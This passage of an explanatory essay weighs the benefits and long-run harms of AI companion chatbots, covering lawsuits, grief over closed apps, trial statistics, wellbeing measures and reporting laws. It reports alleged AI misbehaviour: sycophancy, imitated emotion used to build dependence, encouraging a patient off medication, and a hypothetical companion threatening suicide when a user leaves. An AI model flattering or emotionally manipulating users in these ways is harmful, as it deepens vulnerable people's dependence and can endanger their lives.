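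The Raine case is now one of 12 that a San Francisco court is handling together. The lawyers' request to combine them described eight cases, five of which involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). More suits followed in October, including one concerning Mathias Habib, who was 15. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If that is correct, OpenAI can't point to earlier suicidal thoughts in its defense, as it has in the Raine case, though teenagers often hide such thoughts.

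*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed in the same week. The attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users and makes them dependent. The states may be able to prove that OpenAI misled people without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

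Families usually have to prove that the product more likely than not caused the death. This can be impossible from statistics alone. Suppose 12 of a product's users die by suicide in a year, and ten of them would have died without it. The product caused two deaths, but the chance that it caused any given one is only one in six, so every family would lose. Each family therefore has to use the transcripts to show that their child was one of the two. Because a horrifying transcript can sway a jury, juries may blame the product for more than two of the deaths.

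### Grief for a lost companion

Users have also lost companions because of decisions by the companies that run them. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, Banks interviewed its subscribers and found that many were grieving. Earlier that year, the maker of Replika stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play, and users complained that partners they had known for years had turned cold. Some users mourned GPT-4o as they would a friend. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying customers after protests, and withdrew it from the consumer app in February 2026.

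Their grief shows that the companion mattered to them, but not whether it was good for them. People grieve for a kind father and for a husband who hit them. Distress alone doesn't show harmful dependence either, since Ruth would miss her sister too.

To tell a valuable bond from a harmful dependence, we would have to look at how people were doing after the first distress had passed. Suppose we measured loneliness on a scale from 0 to 100 six months after an app shut down. The table gives invented averages for three groups of similar people.

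| What the companion was | People who still have one | People who lost theirs | People who never had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valuable bond | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| A harmful dependence | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 40 | 60 | 50 |

Ruth might cry for a fortnight after losing the app in any of these rows. In the first, the app was making her less lonely, and losing it puts her back where she would have been without it. In the second, she is better off without it, as most people who quit smoking are. In the third, the app comforted her, but her sister stopped ringing while she was using it, so losing it leaves her lonelier than if she had never installed it.

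A closure makes part of this comparison fairly easy. Every user loses their companion at once, however their lives are going, so researchers could compare Soulmate's users with those of a similar app that stayed open. Finding comparable people who never had a companion is harder. Ideally, researchers would randomly assign people to have a companion or not before anyone started. Nobody appears to have followed Soulmate's users in this way.

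Some users mourned GPT-4o, and some families blame it for deaths. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* notes that critics found the model too agreeable, and that the coordinated lawsuits concern its behaviour. The users and the families could both be right, because the same agreeable manner might comfort a lonely widow and encourage a deluded man.

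### Why a trial will usually miss the worst outcomes

If an AI companion caused one suicide a year for every 100,000 users, a year-long trial in which 2,000 people used it would have only about a 2% chance of including even one such death. A month-long trial of the same size would have less than a 0.2% chance, assuming the risk is the same all year. To have a 95% chance of including one, researchers would need about 300,000 people to use it for a year.

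Even then, they wouldn't know that the product was responsible, because about nine people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year anyway. They would need about 15 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of ten per 100,000 from nine.

Average scores won't show the deaths either. If one person in 100,000 falls from 50 to 0 on a wellbeing scale, the average falls by 0.0005 points, or 0.000025 standard deviations (SD) if the SD is 20. The month-long British trial estimated the effect of a friendlier chatbot on emotional health at zero, give or take 0.05 SD, a margin 2,000 times as large as that fall. But if all of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users faced a one-in-100,000 risk of death from it each year, 9,000 people would die each year.

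The benefit that students reported to Maples and colleagues would be much easier to confirm, if it is real. If Replika prevented suicide attempts in 3% of users, for example by lowering the rate from 4% to 1%, a trial with about 420 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

For rarer harms, individual cases may be the only early warning. Doctors discovered that thalidomide caused birth defects by noticing an unusual number of babies with malformed limbs. Relatively few cases were enough because such malformations were otherwise very rare. Suicide and psychosis are more common, so a similar number of cases among chatbot users is much weaker evidence that the chatbots caused them.

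A company can fix some problems without knowing how common they are. If an AI companion threatens to kill itself when a user tries to leave, the company should stop these threats whether they happen to one user in a thousand or one in a million, because hardly anyone would be worse off without them.

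## How to weigh benefit against long-run cost for one product

Most changes to a companion help some users and hurt others, so they are harder to decide on than whether to remove suicide threats. Suppose the company behind Ruth's app has two versions ready. The warm one says it has missed her and is delighted by everything she tells it. The reserved one is friendly and useful but doesn't claim to have feelings. The company could learn within a week which version people like more. To learn which is better for them, it would have to do roughly the following:

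1. Name the decision and the alternative.
2. Choose the outcomes, and when to measure them, before seeing any data.
3. Check that each quick measure predicts the slow outcome it stands in for.
4. Keep a random group of users on the alternative for a long time.
5. Report results by type of user as well as on average.
6. Look for severe but rare harm separately.
7. Write down in advance which result would stop the release.

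This comparison uses the reserved version as the alternative because the company could ship it instead. A company deciding whether to sell a companion at all would need to compare users with a group of people who don't have one.

Choosing outcomes early matters because a company that measures enough of them will find one that seems to improve. Even if the warm version has no effect on any of 20 unrelated outcomes, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significantly better by luck.

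Choosing how long to measure needs the same care, because an effect may appear late. When Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to go without AI for two weeks, participants felt no more competent or in control of their lives at the end than the comparison group did. Two weeks later, the groups differed by 0.18 SD on both measures, which may be a delayed effect or chance. A company could plan to measure after one, three and twelve months, and say beforehand that it will base its decision on the twelve-month result.

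### Ratings, payments and wellbeing-years

The company also has to choose a measure of benefit. The cheapest is a rating, such as Ruth's five stars at midnight.

Economists often prefer to ask how much someone would have to be paid to give up a product for a while. If Ruth would go without her app for a month for $30 but not for $20, a month of it is worth between $20 and $30 to her. This improves on ratings because she has to weigh the app against other things she could have. To encourage honest answers, researchers can ask her to accept or refuse each amount on a list, then carry out one of her choices at random.

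The best-known reason to distrust such payments is a study of Facebook. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had a random group of users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Users had demanded payment to leave, yet those who left reported slightly higher wellbeing than those who stayed. They spent more time watching television alone and with family and friends, so Facebook had been displacing both of the things that Ruth's app might displace. Afterwards they used Facebook much less and asked for less money to give it up.

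One explanation is that people had misjudged what Facebook did for them and realized this after leaving. But they may also have wanted things from it that a wellbeing questionnaire doesn't measure. Those who left knew less about the news, for example, and someone can reasonably pay to be well informed even if it makes her no happier. A desire theorist might therefore trust the payment more, while a hedonist might trust the questionnaire more. Facebook is also where people's friends are, so someone who would be happier if everybody left can still lose out by leaving on her own. This last explanation hardly applies to Ruth, whose sister isn't on her app.

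Habit is another explanation, and Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, built a model of it. In their model, using something now makes a person want it more later:

Habit next period = ρ × (habit now + use now)

Here ρ is a number from 0 to just under 1 that sets how much of the habit carries over. The model also includes temptation. In the morning, Ruth values the evening's conversation at what it is worth to her. In the evening, she chooses as if each minute were worth an extra γ. If γ is above zero, she talks for longer than she would have chosen that morning. Those extra minutes strengthen her habit, which makes the next evening's conversation more appealing. She may also underestimate γ, and so talk for longer each night than she expected.

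To estimate these quantities, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. For three weeks, they paid a random group $2.50 for each hour that participants cut from their use. That group used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Because use stayed lower after the payments ended, the results suggest that the apps are habit-forming.

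Another randomly assigned group could set daily time limits for themselves. 78% chose limits that restricted their use, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. According to the model, removing temptation permanently would cut use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%, because the habit would weaken too. The 48-minute estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and the participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic. Still, the 22-minute drop is hard to explain if people were already using their phones exactly as much as they wanted to.

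In this model, the payment a user would demand to give up an app can rise without the app getting any better for them. If the company asks Ruth at 10:58 p.m. how much she would need, temptation will raise her answer. By breakfast the temptation will mostly be gone, but her habit will still affect the answer. People in the experiment were also willing to give up $4.20, on average, to keep the time limits for three weeks. So the same person might demand money to quit an app and also forgo money to use it less.

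A company could reduce this problem by asking people who have just spent a month without the product. Their answers would be better informed, though they would come only from people willing to give it up for a month. The payment someone would accept also depends on their income. A lonely man on a small pension might accept $15 to give up a companion he loves, while a banker who barely uses hers might refuse $100.

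*Wellbeing-years* avoid the problem of income. One wellbeing-year is one extra point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. If the app keeps Ruth at 6.5 for two years when she would otherwise have been at 6, she gains one wellbeing-year. Ten people who each gain a tenth of a point for a year also gain one wellbeing-year in total.

All three measures can be fooled, though by different things.

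| Measure | What the company asks Ruth | How a product could score well without helping her |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How good was that conversation? | It flatters her |
| Payment | What would you need to go without the app for a month? | It builds a habit that is unpleasant to break |
| Wellbeing-years | How satisfied are you with your life? | She stops wanting the friends she has lost touch with |

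Wellbeing-years seem the best main measure, because they cover her whole life and include how long an effect lasts. But some people answer 7 to everything, and a life satisfaction score doesn't show whether the company has deceived her. Recording her contact with other people as well would be sensible, because it would capture some of the loss in the last row.

### Predicting the slow outcome early

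Few companies want to wait a year before every release. People who run experiments at digital companies rank this among their most important problems, because most such experiments last two weeks or less while the companies care about long-term effects. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, offer a partial solution that they first circulated in 2019. It combines several early measures into one prediction of the slow outcome. For Ruth's app, it would work like this:

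1. The company takes people who used an earlier version for a year and works out how their early measures relate to their life satisfaction at the end.
2. It runs a short experiment with the new version and records the same early measures.
3. It uses the relationship from the first step to predict everyone's life satisfaction after a year. This prediction is the surrogate index.
4. It compares the average prediction for people on the new version with the average for people on the alternative.

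Suppose that among earlier users, each extra point of first-month rating (out of 100) was associated with life satisfaction 0.01 points higher a year later, and each extra person they saw or called in a week with life satisfaction 0.05 points higher. In a new experiment, the warm version raises ratings by 7 points and reduces contact by 0.6 people a week. The predicted effect on life satisfaction is 7 × 0.01 − 0.6 × 0.05, a gain of 0.04 points.

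But this could easily be wrong. Earlier users may have rated the chatbot highly because it had helped them with something, and that help may have improved their year. If the warm version gets its extra 7 points from flattery, those points may predict nothing. Leaving them out makes the effect a loss of 0.03 points, and the company would have shipped the worse version even though it applied the statistical method correctly.

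The method requires that, once we know a user's early measures, knowing which version she used wouldn't help us predict how her life will go. Athey and colleagues call this *surrogacy*, and use clickbait to show how it can fail. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were probably interested in buying. A clickbait advertisement gets more clicks without making anyone more interested, so clicks no longer predict sales. Similarly, a warmer chatbot may get higher ratings without making its users' lives any better. The method also requires that the early measures relate to the later outcome in the same way for earlier users and new ones. That could fail if the earlier users mostly wanted recipes and the new ones are lonely.

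Using several early measures helps. Time spent on the advertiser's website would expose some of the clickbait, and asking Ruth the next morning whether she was glad she stayed up might expose some of the flattery. But the company can't test the surrogacy assumption with the early experiment and the old records alone, so at some point it has to wait and see how people's lives went.

Athey and colleagues did this kind of check with a job training programme in California. Using only the first six quarters of data, they predicted its effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than if they had waited for the full nine years of data. A wider check gave less favourable results. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) applied the method to nine trials in poorer countries that followed people for 5 to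 20 years, including trials of cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. The predictions underestimated positive effects by 0.05 SD on average.

That error may be tolerable for a cash grant with a large effect, but it is as large as many of the disputed effects of chatbots. It also may not run in the same direction. An index that leaves out some benefits will underestimate the total benefit, but one that relies on ratings could overestimate the benefit of a flattering product. Bernard and colleagues didn't find that the error depended on how accurately the index predicted outcomes in the old data. So a company can't conclude that its index compares versions well just because it accurately predicts which users will be happy.

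A better test is to check, across many past experiments, whether the versions that did better on the index also did better on the slow outcome. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) develops a method for doing this with medical trials. A company that has run hundreds of experiments could do the same if it had followed some of them for long enough.

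First-session ratings were a poor proxy for later emotional health in the month-long British trial. People assigned to emotional topics initially rated the AI 3.9 points more likeable and 2.6 points more engaging than people assigned to politics did. Kirk and colleagues found that the emotional-topics group nonetheless ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than the politics group. A company choosing between the two kinds of conversation based on first-session ratings would have picked the one with the slightly worse outcome.

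### Keeping a comparison group

If the company releases the warm version to everyone, it can't learn how the reserved version would have affected them. It could instead ask for volunteers and keep a random half of them on the reserved version for a year. Both groups should get the same safety fixes and new features, because otherwise the company would be comparing an old product with a new one.

It should also survey everyone it assigned, including people who have left, because those whom the warm version made miserable may have deleted it.

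Averages can hide large differences between users even if everybody answers. In *Digital addiction*, a brief on their phone experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that lack of self-control adds less than 10 minutes of social media a day for 22% of people and more than an hour for 32%. An AI companion might similarly raise life satisfaction by 0.1 points for 80% of users and lower it by 0.3 points for the other 20%. The average would be a gain of 0.02 points, a change that no user would experience.

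The company should choose the groups in advance, for the same reason it chooses the outcomes in advance. For a companion, sensible groups would be people who were very lonely at the start, people who live alone, people who already use the app every night, and teenagers. Ruth and the housebound man might both use it every night, so asking new users what they did last Tuesday evening would also help to tell such people apart.

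Deaths and psychotic episodes need a separate process, because even a large trial will usually miss them. They also shouldn't go into the same total as other effects. Suppose the warm version caused the deaths of ten people in a million users, and those ten would each have lived another 40 years at a life satisfaction of 7. If death counts as zero, which is disputable, the loss is 2,800 wellbeing-years. A gain of 0.0028 points for one year for everyone else would balance that loss, but very few people would accept this as a reason to leave the fault in place.

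The company should also count severe harm that the product may have prevented, since a few users say that a companion stopped them from killing themselves. It needs people who review serious cases from both versions as they come in and who can order a fix before the year ends.

The last step is to set a stopping rule, and its wording can decide the outcome. Suppose the trial estimates an effect of zero, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05 SD. A company that promised to stop if the trial demonstrates harm will release the warm version, but one that promised to stop unless the trial rules out a loss of more than 0.03 SD will not. The first rule is easiest to pass with a small, imprecise trial, whereas the second gives the company a reason to run a large one. The second rule seems better for a product that people use when they are lonely, at least if an acceptable version already exists.

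The rule should also limit dependence, for example by setting a maximum increase in the number of users who say they have tried to cut down and failed. Somebody whose bonus doesn't depend on the release should hold the company to the rule. Before the flattering GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's testers thought something was off, but the company had no rule that required it to weigh their concerns against good ratings.

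### A warm version against a reserved one

We can now try to quantify the decision using the inputs listed in the table. Only two come from a study, and both need further assumptions before we can use them.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People who get the warm version | 1,000,000 | Assumption |
| SD of life satisfaction | 2 points | Assumption |
| Average effects the evidence allows | −0.05 to +0.05 SD | Kirk and colleagues, for emotional health after a month; we assume it also applies to life satisfaction and lasts a year |
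| Average gain in the first year | 0.02 points each | Assumption |
| Extra users who become dependent | 1 in 23 | Kirk and colleagues, for people who wanted the AI more while liking it less; we assume this is dependence |
| Average gain after the first year | None | Assumption |

With an SD of 2 points, 0.05 SD is 0.1 points. Over a year, 0.1 points for each of a million people comes to 100,000 wellbeing-years. So a trial that detects no effect on emotional health is compatible with anything from a loss of 100,000 wellbeing-years to a gain of 100,000. The choice could still matter a lot, because 100,000 wellbeing-years is as much as 50,000 people would lose if each became two points less satisfied with life for a year.

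The assumed gain of 0.02 points per user comes to 20,000 wellbeing-years. A gain of 0.02 points is 0.01 SD, which is well inside the range but probably overstates the warm version's benefit, since the trial's best estimate was zero.

The number needed to harm was 23, so out of a million people, about 43,500 more become dependent with the warm version than with the reserved one. The two versions break even if each of these people later loses 0.46 points for a year (20,000 divided by 43,500), a fall from 7 to about 6.5 on the ten-point scale. If they lose more than that, the warm version does more harm than good.

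This part of the calculation counts only losses after the first year. The average gain of 0.02 points already covers everyone, including people who became dependent in March and were miserable by August, so subtracting their first-year losses from the 20,000 would count those losses twice. If one of them loses a point in the first year and half a point in the second, only the half point counts here.

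We don't have to know the later loss exactly to use this result. If we think it is about 0.2 points for a year, the warm version is better by about 11,300 wellbeing-years, but if we think it is a full point, the reserved version is better by about 23,500. If we think there is a 30% chance that dependence lowers people's wellbeing by a point and a 70% chance that it has no effect, the expected loss is 0.3 points, and the warm version is still slightly better.

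A simple formula makes it easier to try other assumptions:

Break-even loss = average gain per user × number needed to harm ÷ years the loss lasts

The number of users cancels out. It affects how much is at stake, but not which version is better.

| What we change | Later loss per year at which the versions break even |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.46 points |
| The loss lasts three years | 0.15 points |
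| Warmth also draws users from practical topics into emotional ones (1 in 11) | 0.22 points |
| Only a fifth of the extra users are really dependent (1 in 115) | 2.3 points |
| The average gain is 0.1 points, the top of the range | 2.3 points |
| The average gain is 0.002 points | 0.05 points |
| There is no average gain | Any loss at all |

The answer depends mostly on whether the average user gains anything and whether the pattern in the trial is really dependence. Nobody has measured either well. If liking for the AI fell mainly because people got bored, the fourth row may be closer to the truth than the first. The figure of 1 in 23 is also uncertain, with a rough 95% interval that runs from almost no extra cases to about 87,000. At the upper end, the break-even loss is 0.23 points.

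In the total, small gains for many people can offset large losses for a few, even though hardly anyone would notice a gain of 0.02 points and many would notice a loss of half a point. Counting losses double for people who end up badly off would halve the break-even figure, to 0.23. The choice of weight is an ethical judgement that a trial can't settle, and the company should state which weight it is using.

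It would be hard to settle this with a bigger trial of the same kind, because the company would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.01 SD. The later loss would be just as hard to detect in the average, because at the break-even point the total loss equals the total gain and is spread over the same million people.

The company could run a much cheaper trial among the users where the loss should be concentrated, those who say they enjoy the app less but find it harder to leave. It would offer a random half of them the reserved version. If dependence lowers these people's scores by 0.46 points and switching undoes the loss, the trial would need only about 300 people in each group. The test would be imperfect because some of them might miss the warm version badly at first, and switching after a year isn't the same as never having started. But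 it could show within six months whether the table's first row or its fourth is more accurate.

Ruth's own decision is easier in one way, because she doesn't need to know the app's average effect across users. She could go without the app for a month, writing down each Sunday how satisfied she is and whom she has spoken to, and then do the same for a month while using it. Two months of answers would give her a noisy estimate of the app's effect on her.

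### What the law requires companies to report

Current laws on companion chatbots require very little of this. California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, requires operators to have and publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts. They must also tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention their protocols and how many times they referred users to crisis services. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts.

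A count of referrals is hard to interpret alone. It could double because twice as many users were in crisis, because the company got better at noticing crises, or because it gained customers. Dividing the count by the number of users would correct only for the growth in customers. New York's law on AI companions also requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion isn't human, but it doesn't require a yearly report on how users are doing.

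Neither law requires a company to measure loneliness, dependence or time with other people, or to keep a comparison group, so a company could comply with both without learning whether Ruth still rings her sister. Allcott and colleagues want policymakers to secure access to social media platforms' data so that researchers can tell addictive features from merely engaging ones. If outside researchers had similar access to companion apps' records, and permission to survey consenting users, they could replace several of the assumptions in the calculation above with measurements.
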